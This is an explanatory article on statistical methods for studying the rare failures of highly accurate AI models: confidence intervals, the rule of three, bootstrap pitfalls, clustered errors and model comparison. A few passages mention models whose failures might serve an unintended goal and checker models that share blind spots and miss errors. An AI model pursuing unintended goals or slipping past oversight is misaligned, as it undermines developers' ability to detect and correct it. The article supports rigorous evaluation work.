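# Statistical pitfalls in studying the rare failures of highly accurate AI models

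## Few failures and the statistics used on them

The best AI models now answer nearly every question on many standard tests correctly, which leaves researchers few failures to study. From these failures, researchers try to learn how often a model fails, how uncertain that figure is, and whether the failures share a cause. They mostly use methods from a first statistics course, but many of these methods assume large samples and can mislead when there are only tens of failures.

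Suppose a researcher asks a model 2,000 questions, once each, and it gets 20 wrong. Its measured accuracy of 99% is fairly reliable because it is based on all 2,000 questions. But to study what kinds of question the model gets wrong, or whether another model makes the same mistakes, the researcher has to rely mostly on the 20 wrong answers.

### Why accurate models leave so few cases

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers stop using benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which they compare models. Models score below 50% on a new benchmark, then improve until their scores level off, often around 90–95%. Researchers then call the benchmark "saturated", attribute the remaining errors to faults in the questions, and move on to a harder one. Vendrow and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty questions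 in fifteen such benchmarks by hand and found that models still made real errors. OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting, the best performer among the models they tried in early 2025, made 13 errors on 2,752 text questions. Anyone studying how o1 failed on this material therefore had only 13 cases, ten of them from just two of the fourteen text benchmarks.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) scored 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation, meaning how hard it is to tell the top five models apart, and rated 29 of them highly or very highly saturated. Not all of these benchmarks necessarily have near-perfect scores, because leading models can also bunch together at middling ones. The ratings also depend on how much weight the index gives to the size of a test. When Akhtar and colleagues changed that weight, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed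 in the same saturation band, though their ranking hardly moved. They also warn that bunched scores can hide weaknesses that the models still have.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured such a hidden difference in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They generated a very large number of variants of grade-school word problems by swapping names and numbers, and took each model's majority answer over repeated attempts. On one problem about a fish, gpt-oss-20b was wrong on 0.0254% of the variants and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%, or 2.4 times as often. A test of 2,000 such variants would produce on average 0.5 failures from the first model and 1.2 from the second, so the two would usually look alike. The study covered only small models and one type of problem, and the researchers had to leave out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to count. But the same arithmetic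 applies in settings that matter more, such as refusing dangerous requests. Over a million requests, a model with 99.9% reliability would fail about 1,000 times, and one with 99.999% reliability about 10 times.

Meanwhile the number of requests has grown enormous. OpenAI alone says that it has more than a billion active users, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. A failure can easily be too rare for the test and still happen constantly in use:

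| Failure rate | Average failures in 2,000 runs | Chance of seeing none in 2,000 runs | Average failures in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | practically zero | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 2 | 14% | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 82% | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.02 | 98% | 10,000 |

Much larger tests help, but they can still miss very rare failures. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, deleted the last reply and had a newer model write a new one. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but still could not expect to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

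### What researchers want from the failures

An engineer might just want to fix the 20 errors. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI models pursue the goals their developers intended, also want to know whether a few odd cases are the first sign of something general about a model or are noise. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the preceding six months alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

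The failures may be random slips on questions the model usually answers correctly, or they may come from a blind spot that many models share. Vendrow and colleagues asked models about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, after which "it" got full of ink, and most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Shared mistakes matter because developers increasingly use one model to check another, and a checker with the same blind spot will miss the error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for their accuracy.

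The most worrying possibility is that the failures serve a goal nobody intended. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's errors into a steady part, which tends towards the same wrong outcome each time, and a part that varies between attempts. They argue that the failures of very capable models will look like the pursuit of a wrong goal if the steady part dominates, and more like industrial accidents if the varying part does.

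However, failing consistently does not by itself show that a model has a goal. In another of the word problems that Kim and colleagues used, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when the fraction 2/7 appeared in a certain place. In their printed example, the model correctly halved 168 to get 84, but then gave two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The error is very consistent, but it looks like a quirk of arithmetic.

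The made-up test cannot even separate slips from steady errors, because the model answered each question only once. Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 answers per question so that they could tell the two apart.

### Items, runs and failures

An *item* is one question, prompt or task in a test. A *run* is one answer or attempt that a model produces on an item, and an item can have many runs. A *failure* is a run that actually has the unwanted outcome, whether a wrong answer or a harmful or unauthorised act. Researchers work with *recorded failures*, which are runs that the answer key or the grader (the person, program or language model that judges them) marked as failures, sometimes by mistake. The made-up test has 2,000 items with one run each. For now, we assume that all 20 of its recorded failures are real.

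The *failure rate* is the probability of a failure on a run drawn from a stated population of items. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) estimated how often OpenAI models misbehave by having them continue conversations that members of the public had shared two to three years earlier, and compared the results with rates in current ChatGPT traffic. For three recent models, the two rates differed by a factor of roughly three on average. For the kinds of misbehaviour most tied to agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Both measurements used the same models on different conversations, so a claim such as "this model fails 1% of the time" is incomplete unless it names the population.

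### How much the count varies by chance

Suppose that the model's true failure rate is exactly 1%. Another 2,000 items from the same population would probably not produce exactly 20 failures again. The *binomial distribution* gives the probability of each possible count. If each of n runs fails independently with probability p, then the probability of exactly k failures is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

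The product of the last two factors is the probability of one arrangement of k failures and n − k successes, and the fraction is the number of possible arrangements. The average number of failures is np, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is √(np(1 − p)). With n = 2,000 and p = 0.01, the average is 20 and the standard deviation is about 4.5, and about 96% of repeats would give between 12 and 29 failures.

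For k = 0 the formula becomes (1 − p)^n, which gives the chances of seeing no failures in the table above. Sheahan and Carroll use the same formula to calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in their sample of about 100,000 conversations.

The independence assumption holds for one run on each of 2,000 separately drawn items, even if some items are much harder than others. It does not hold for ten runs on each of 200 items, because a single item that the model always gets wrong would be counted as ten separate failures.

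Dividing the standard deviation of the count by n gives the *standard error* of the estimated rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.22 percentage points in the example. Kim and colleagues use this formula to show that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million would take about ten million runs.

A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. For 20 failures in 2,000 runs, a standard method gives a 95% interval from about 0.6% to 1.5%. If many researchers repeated the study and computed an interval the same way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. The share that actually do is the method's *coverage*, which for some common formulas falls well below 95% when failures are few. Researchers can check coverage by simulating the study many times. In a chart comparing the efficiency of their methods, Kim and colleagues aimed for 99% coverage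 and kept only estimates whose measured coverage was within one percentage point of that.

### Twenty cases, not 2,000

The 2,000 items were enough to estimate how often the model fails. The next question is whether negation makes it more likely to fail. Suppose that half of the items contain a negation such as "not" or "never", and that 12 of the 20 failures fall on those items.

To *condition* on something is to restrict attention to the cases where it holds. When we condition on failure, 12 of the 20 items, or 60%, contain a negation. When we condition on negation, 12 of the 1,000 items, or 1.2%, are failures, compared with 0.8% of the other items. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the makeup of the failures and the second is a failure rate. Interpreting the 60% also requires the share of negated items in the whole test. If 60% of all items contained a negation, we would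 expect a 60% share among the failures by chance. The correct answers are needed only to work out that overall share.

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. If negation made no difference, each failure would be equally likely to occur on either kind of item, as with a coin toss. Twenty tosses give a split of 12 to 8 or more lopsided about half the time, so the p-value is 0.50 and the pattern is no evidence that negation matters. The split would have to reach 15 to 5 for the p-value to fall below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result "significant".

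*Statistical power* is the probability that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Suppose a model fails one and a half times as often on negated items, so that in the long run they make up 60% of its failures. With 20 failures, the power to detect this is about 13%. It reaches 80% only if the model fails four times as often on negated items. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the failure rates are equal. If the true ratio is one and a half, a significant excess of failures on negated items would overstate it, because significance requires a split of at least 15 to 5, which is a ratio of three.

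One might hope to do better by bringing the other 1,980 items back in and comparing 1.2% with 0.8% directly. The ratio of the two rates is 1.5. Statisticians usually work out the uncertainty of such a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where its standard error is

√(1/12 − 1/1,000 + 1/8 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.45

The 12 and the 8 are the numbers of failures in each group, and the thousands are the numbers of items. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 3.7, so the model might fail less often on negated items or well over three times as often. The number of items has little effect on the standard error. If the test had ten times as many items but the same 12 and 8 failures, the standard error would change from 0.454 to 0.456. For any question about how the model fails, the sample size is effectively 20, and it can be smaller if several of the failures have the same cause, as with the fraction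 2/7.

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by treating the 2,000 recorded results as a stand-in for the population. The analyst draws 2,000 of them at random with replacement (some come up twice, others not at all), recomputes the figure of interest, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the recomputed figures serves as the error bar. Kim and colleagues used the same idea to reduce computation. They stored between 16 and 40 answers for each input and redrew from those instead of doing fresh runs. On the made-up test, the failures in every redrawn data set are copies of the same 20. If the model has another way of failing that did not come up, redrawing cannot reveal it, which is one reason bootstrap intervals become unreliable when failures are few.

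### The order of an analysis

An analysis of rare failures goes through roughly these steps:

1. Estimate the failure rate, including when the test found no failures at all.
2. Put error bars on it, and check whether the bootstrap can supply them with so few cases.
3. Check that the recorded failures are real and not mistakes by the answer key or the grader.
4. Ask how the failures came into the sample. Cases that turned up in a random test differ from cases that someone went looking for.
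5. Forecast failures too rare for the test to have caught.
6. Compare models on their wrong answers, allowing for the agreement that chance would produce.
7. Run the same items repeatedly to see whether the errors are steady or vary between runs.
8. Search the failures for patterns, keeping count of how many patterns were tried.
9. Look for the errors that auditors have found in published machine learning papers.
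10. Decide whether the evidence supports any conclusion about the model's alignment.

The order isn't strict. If the analyst finds at step 3 that two of the 20 recorded failures are errors in the answer key, they have to go back to step 1 with a count of 18.

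## Estimating a failure rate from few or no failures

The best single estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. Calculating a range of plausible rates around that estimate is harder. The formula most people learn first gives a range that is too narrow when there are few failures and has zero width when there are none.

### The textbook interval

If k of n runs fail, the estimated rate is k/n, which statisticians write as p̂. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), but p is the very thing we don't know, so the textbook method puts p̂ in its place. The resulting 95% interval, known as the Wald interval, is

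p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. We can use a bell curve because the average of many independent results approximately follows one (the *central limit theorem*). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends these intervals for tests of language models, and they work well when a test has plenty of both failures and successes.

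If a test has no failures in 1,000 runs, the estimated failure rate is 0. The standard error is then also 0, and the interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT) runs from 0% to 0%, as if the researcher had proved that the model never fails. With one failure, the interval runs from −0.10% to 0.30%, although a rate cannot be negative. The lower end falls below zero whenever there are one, two or three failures, however large the test. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

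The interval also misses the true rate too often, which is a less visible fault. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains a true rate of 0.5%. This coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 runs and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because one failure in 591 runs gives an interval that reaches just above 0.5%, while one failure in 592 gives an interval that stops just below it. A model with a 0.5% failure rate produces exactly one failure about 15% of the time, so coverage falls by about 15 points. Brown and colleagues also showed that coverage can be as low as about 87%, even in very large tests, when the expected number of failures is at least five, the condition under which many textbooks consider the interval safe.

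### Intervals for small counts

The *Wilson interval* uses the standard error at the true rate instead of the estimated one. It keeps every value of p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives, with z = 1.96,

[k + z²/2 ± z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

Because z² is about 4, the centre of this interval is roughly the rate we would get after adding two failures and two successes to the data. The *Agresti–Coull interval* adds these four made-up results and then applies the Wald formula. It is easy to remember, but it can still go below zero. For no failures in 1,000, it runs from about −0.1% to 0.5%.

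The 95% *Clopper–Pearson interval* is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. Its coverage is never below 95% and is usually higher, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

*Bayesian intervals* start from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the rate before the test. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After k failures in n runs, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(k + a, n − k + b) distribution, called the *posterior*. The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. The flat prior, with a = b = 1, makes all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely. The *Jeffreys prior*, with a = b = ½, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1.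 If there are no failures, Brown and colleagues set the lower limit of the Jeffreys interval to zero.

For a test of 1,000 runs, the 95% intervals are:

| Method | 0 failures | 1 failure | 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.06% to 0.94% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.38% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.21% to 1.17% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.37% | 0.003% to 0.56% | 0.16% to 1.16% |
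| Beta, flat prior | 0.003% to 0.37% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.22% to 1.16% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 0.25% | 0.01% to 0.47% | 0.19% to 1.09% |

With five failures, the last four methods give nearly the same result. With none, the Jeffreys upper limit is about a third lower than the others, even though statisticians regard both the Jeffreys and flat priors as neutral. The two priors differ more when used to predict future failures. The posterior mean implies about 1,000 failures in the next million runs under the flat prior and about 500 under the Jeffreys prior.

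*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of this kind of conflict and recommends a prior that reflects what the analyst knows, such as the failure rates of similar models. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the flat prior, arguing that the information for a better one is usually missing or unreliable and that a badly chosen prior would bias the result. Either way, when there are no failures, part of the answer comes from the prior, so a careful analyst would report the result under more than one.

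### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies, generated 200 data sets for each one at test sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and measured each method's coverage. In small tests, the coverage of Wald and bootstrap intervals was well below the stated level, and at 100 questions the 95% Wald interval had a coverage of only 92.5%. Coverage stayed close to the stated level for the Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a flat prior, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary.

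The simulation provides little evidence about highly accurate models because the true accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so on average only one in 100 was above 99%. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated it with fixed accuracies, the highest was 95%. The main design also favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same prior that the method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When the true accuracies came from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small tests, though the problem shrank quickly as the data grew.

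For a model that fails 1% of the time, we can calculate the coverage exactly from the binomial formula. Such a model has a 37% chance of no failures in 100 runs, and the Wald interval misses the true rate whenever that happens. So the Wald interval's coverage is 63%, far below the 92.5% average. Coverage is 92% for the Wilson and flat-prior intervals, and 98% for the Clopper–Pearson and Jeffreys intervals.

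McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated that with about 600 runs, the Wald interval has a coverage of 93.1% at a failure rate of 1%, 45.2% at 0.1% and 5.8% at 0.01%. Bowyer and colleagues direct their warning at tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but the number of questions is a poor guide when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.01%, a test of 6,000 questions would most likely have no failures.

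McGrath and Burke suggest planning tests by the *relative* margin of error, the half-width of the interval as a fraction of the rate. Under the Wald formula, a relative margin r requires

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p)

runs. For a margin of 40% of the rate, that is about 2,400 runs at a rate of 1% and 24,000 at 0.1%. In both cases the expected number of failures is about 24. McGrath and Burke recommend margins between 10% and 50%, which correspond to roughly 380 and 15 failures. The 20 failures in the made-up test of 2,000 questions are therefore near the low end of what they consider useful.

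Which interval to use depends on how rare the failures are. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (Kahouadji, 2025) covered tests of up to 1,000 runs and rates down to 1%. It found that the adjusted Wilson (Agresti–Coull) interval, which adds four made-up results, did better overall than the other two. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) also prefers Agresti–Coull for independent data. At very low rates, however, the Wilson interval can miss the true rate too often. Brown and colleagues found that its coverage drops to 84% when only about 0.18 failures are expected in the test, because a single failure puts the lower limit above the true rate. Clopper–Pearson avoids this drop in coverage. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative", but its extra width seems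 worth accepting when fewer than one failure is expected per test.

### When no run fails

A clean test still sets a limit on how high the failure rate can be. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of no failures in n independent runs, (1 − p)^n, is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

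This is the *rule of three*. The bound is one-sided, with the whole 5% error probability at the upper end. The two-sided intervals in the table put only 2.5% there, so Clopper–Pearson gives 3.7/n rather than 3/n.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, published in the Journal of the American Medical Association. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to apply it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero in more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a particular complication cannot rule out a risk of almost 6%.

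For an AI model, 300 clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, which is not enough to claim that the rate is well below 1%. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time gets through 300 runs without a failure 4.9% of the time, so a one-sided 95% bound barely excludes a 1% rate, and the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval still includes it. Sheahan and Carroll's figure of 0.003% for their 100,000 conversations comes from the same rule, 3 divided by the number of trials.

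A single failure raises the one-sided bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the 3/n rule for losing its simplicity as soon as there is a failure, and for becoming too pessimistic when analysts combine several bounds. Suppose a researcher tests each of a task's ten steps separately and gets 1,000 clean runs for each. The correct 95% bound on the sum of the ten failure rates is 0.3%, but adding up the ten separate bounds gives 3%. If the rates did add up to 3%, the chance that all 10,000 runs would be clean would be about one in ten trillion.

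Engineers of safety-critical software have faced the same problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that reliability this high is difficult to demonstrate.

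Fixing faults does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the fix except a long run without failures afterwards. Similarly, if a developer retrains a model after a failure, the earlier failure-free runs came from a different model and cannot simply count towards the new one.

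In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini write that cheaper computing has made very long tests feasible. Doubts about the "test oracle", which decides whether an output is correct, then matter more. For AI models, the oracle is the grader. If it detects only half of the failures, a test with no recorded failures gives an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini also stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, since the same software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.

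### Repeated runs on the same items

All of these formulas assume independent runs, which repeated runs on one item are not. Suppose a model gets 30 runs on each of 50 items, 1,500 in all, and always fails on one item and never on the others. Its 30 failures then carry no more information than one. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of the estimate:

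design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here B is the number of runs per item and ρ (rho) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between items. The *effective sample size* is the number of runs divided by the design effect. The 1,500 runs are equivalent to about 385 independent runs when ρ = 0.1, 97 when ρ = 0.5, and 50 when ρ = 1.

Ignoring the correlation (ρ) between results on texts by the same person can make an otherwise sound confidence interval unreliable. Anglin simulated a classifier with 90% accuracy on texts by 5 to 50 people, with about 30 texts each and a ρ of about 0.11. The ordinary 95% Agresti–Coull interval contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time.

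Groups also occur when several questions share a passage or are translations of one another. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error* for such tests:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score of run i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs in the same group. If runs in a group tend to fail together, the sum is positive and the clustered standard error is larger than SE. For Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was about 3 times the ordinary one on DROP (a reading test with many questions per passage), 1.9 times on a multilingual maths test, and 1.1 times on another reading test.

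In the example with one failing item out of 50, the estimated rate is 2%. The ordinary standard error is 0.36 percentage points and the clustered one is 1.98. The clustered interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, which reflects the uncertainty better but extends below zero, a known fault of Wald intervals. Treating the data as one failure in 50 and using Clopper–Pearson gives an interval of 0.05% to 10.6%.

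Bowyer and colleagues object that clustered errors still rely on the central limit theorem, which now needs a large number of groups. In their simulations of small grouped tests, neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval reached its stated coverage. Intervals from a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate did reach it. The model's posterior was found by importance sampling, which reweights random draws. They knew of no other readily available method for such data. Anglin has since tested one, which puts the effective sample size into the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula and further corrects for the small number of groups. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the corrected Agresti–Coull interval had a coverage of 94.7%. But that simulation used a single average accuracy of 90%, and a test of a 99% accurate model would have far fewer failures for estimating the within-group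 correlation, ρ.

With no failures at all, ρ cannot be estimated and the clustered standard error is zero. If 50 items produce 1,500 runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.2% if failures occur at random, and almost 6% if each item either always fails or never does. The data cannot distinguish between these cases. Running 1,500 different items once each is much better for estimating a failure rate, though repeated runs are needed to tell occasional failures from consistent ones.

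### Telling two models apart

A developer might want to know whether a new model really has half the failure rate of the old one. *Power analysis* works out how many items that takes. For one run per item and two models with failure rates p₁ and p₂, Miller's formula comes down to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

if the two models' results are unrelated. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 0.05 and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the bracket is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 4,700 items per model. At that size we would expect about 47 failures from one model and 23 from the other.

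Miller advises that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, but bases this on an example with a difference of three percentage points. With 1,000 questions per model, the formula gives 80% power to distinguish a 1% failure rate only from rates of about 2.7% or more.

Running both models on the same items usually helps. Some items are hard for both, and their difficulty cancels out when we look at the difference between the models on each item. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores, the standard error of the difference in rates is

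√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

For rare failures, the gain from pairing depends on how many failures the models share. If they share none, the developer still needs about 4,700 items. If the old model also fails on half of the items that the new model gets wrong, about 3,100 are enough, and if it fails on all of them, about 1,600. Pairing requires no extra testing if the developer is running both models on the same items anyway, but it does require the result for each item, which published accuracy figures do not include.

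Only the items on which exactly one model fails provide evidence about which model is better, and there may be very few of them. In the best case, we would expect about eight among 1,600 items. An exact test is safer with so few, because Bowyer and colleagues found that paired intervals based on the central limit theorem also contained the true difference too rarely in small samples. If the two models were equally reliable, each of these failures would be equally likely to come from either model. Five failures that all come from the old model give a p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03. The developer therefore needs at least six to get a p-value below 0.05, and has about a 79% chance of getting them.

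## Bootstrap intervals when failures are few

The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals apply to a single proportion. For more complicated quantities, such as the ratio of two failure rates, analysts often use the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. Some also use it for a single failure rate. Miller notes that OpenAI's evals software uses the bootstrap to compute standard errors, but considers it unnecessary for a simple average over many questions.

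### The percentile bootstrap

Each data set the bootstrap redraws is called a *resample*, and Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000. For the made-up test of 2,000 items with 20 failures, the analyst computes the failure rate in every resample, sorts the rates, and discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% *percentile interval*.

Each draw has a 1% chance of picking a failure, so the number of failures in a resample follows the binomial distribution, and we can calculate the interval directly. The bootstrap interval runs from 12 to 29 failures, or 0.60% to 1.45%. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.61% to 1.54%. With 20 failures, the bootstrap does almost as well as the exact method, although its upper limit is a little low.

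### With only a handful of failures

If the test has no failures, neither does any resample, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If it has k failures in n runs, the chance that a resample misses all of them is

(1 − k/n)^n ≈ e^−k

which is 37% for one failure and 5% for three. For 1,000 runs, the results are:

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Resamples with no failures | 95% percentile interval | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
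|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1 | 37% | 0% to 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 2 | 14% | 0% to 0.5% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 3 | 5% | 0% to 0.7% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.1% to 1.0% | 0.16% to 1.16% |

When a sample contains one, two or three failures, more than 2.5% of its bootstrap resamples contain none, so the lower limit of the 95% percentile interval is zero, even though a model that has failed must have a failure rate above zero.

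The upper limits are too low because resampling simulates how the count would vary if the true rate equaled the observed rate. If one run in 1,000 fails, the observed rate is 0.1%. At that rate, more than three failures in 1,000 runs would be unusual, so the interval stops at 0.3%. But a model with a true rate of 0.5% has a 4% chance of at most one failure in 1,000 runs, so one observed failure doesn't rule out 0.5%, and the exact interval includes it.

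If a test produces one failure on average, the 95% bootstrap percentile interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, as does the Wald interval. This coverage is about the same whether the test has a thousand runs or a million, as long as the expected number of failures is still one.

A bootstrap is *inconsistent* if it keeps misjudging how much an estimate varies, however much data the analyst collects. Donald Andrews proved in 2000 that this can happen when the true value lies on the boundary of its possible range. His example was an average that cannot be negative. A failure rate can cause similar problems when it is so close to its boundary at zero that even a large test produces only a few failures.

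### Ratios and maxima

Suppose a model fails four items on a test where half the items contain a negation. Three of the failures are on items with a negation and one is on an item without, so the failure rate is three times as high on negated items. But 37% of bootstrap resamples leave out the one failure without a negation. The ratio of the two failure rates is then infinite, or undefined if the resample contains no failures. If a resample includes that failure twice and the other three failures three times in total, the ratio falls to 1.5.

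Some software gives no warning when it drops the resamples that have no valid ratio. The upper limit of the 95% interval is then 6, which looks reasonable. An exact calculation gives an interval from about 0.24 to more than 150, so the four failures provide almost no information about the ratio. With 12 and 8 failures, as in the earlier example, this problem almost disappears, because only about one resample in 3,000 leaves out all eight.

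The bootstrap also fails for a maximum, such as the highest harm score that a grader gives to any of 1,000 runs. If no two scores are equal, the chance that a resample includes the highest one is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

The maximum of a bootstrap resample equals the observed maximum 63% of the time and never exceeds it. A fresh test of the same size would exceed it about half the time. Peter Bickel and David Freedman gave the maximum as an example of bootstrap failure in 1981. A larger sample doesn't help, because the 63% hardly depends on the sample size.

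One remedy is the *m-out-of-n bootstrap*, which draws fewer results than the data set contains. A resample of 100 from 1,000 scores includes the highest score only about 10% of the time. But the resamples describe the maximum of a 100-run test, and to convert the answer to a 1,000-run test, the analyst needs to know how the maximum grows with the size of the test.

### Which unit to resample

Probably the most common mistake is to resample individual questions when they come in related groups. The simple bootstrap, like the ordinary standard error, assumes independent units, and Miller warns that such groups invalidate both. The reading test DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

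Suppose that the 2,000 items in the made-up test come from 400 families, each with five variants of one problem, and that the model now gets five runs on each item. It always fails on every item in four families and never fails elsewhere. The failure rate is 1% whichever way we count it, but the interval depends heavily on what we resample:

| Unit resampled | Failures | 95% percentile interval |
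|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 of 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Items | 20 of 2,000 | 0.6% to 1.45% |
| Families | 4 of 400 | 0.25% to 2.0% |

The interval from resampling runs is less than a quarter as wide as the one from resampling families. If the model really fails on 1% of all such families, another test of 400 families might well include three or five failing families instead of four, and in either case the interval from resampling runs would exclude 1%. This nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only when exactly four families fail, which happens about 20% of the time.

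Resampling families raises the coverage to about 90%. It still falls short because only four families failed. The Clopper–Pearson interval for four failing families in 400, from 0.27% to 2.5%, is safer.

The analyst should resample whatever would be new if someone repeated the study. If a repeat would use new problems, the analyst should resample whole families of problems. Resampling only the runs is correct only for a narrower question, such as how much the score would change if the same model were run on the same problems again.

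Extra answers to the same questions can't replace extra questions either. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, going from one answer per question to two reduces the variance of the average score by a third. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

### Resampling only the failures

Analysts who study the causes of failure sometimes bootstrap only the 20 failures. This treats the list of failing items as fixed, even though repeating the test would produce a different list.

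Suppose that ten of the 2,000 items fail every time, another 1,000 fail on 1% of runs, and the rest never fail. One run of the test gives about 20 failures, half of them from the ten items that always fail. A second run would give those ten again and about ten others, nearly all of them new. But a bootstrap resample of 20 failures, drawn with replacement from the original 20, contains on average only about 13 different items. It can never include the roughly 990 items that could have failed but didn't. The error bars will therefore be misleading if the analyst wants to know how many subjects the model has trouble with.

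A better procedure repeats the selection of failures inside every resample. The analyst redraws families or items from the whole test, redraws runs within each, picks out the failures again and computes the statistic. This needs several runs per item, because with only one, an item that passed will pass in every resample, even if it would fail when run again.

### METR's time horizons

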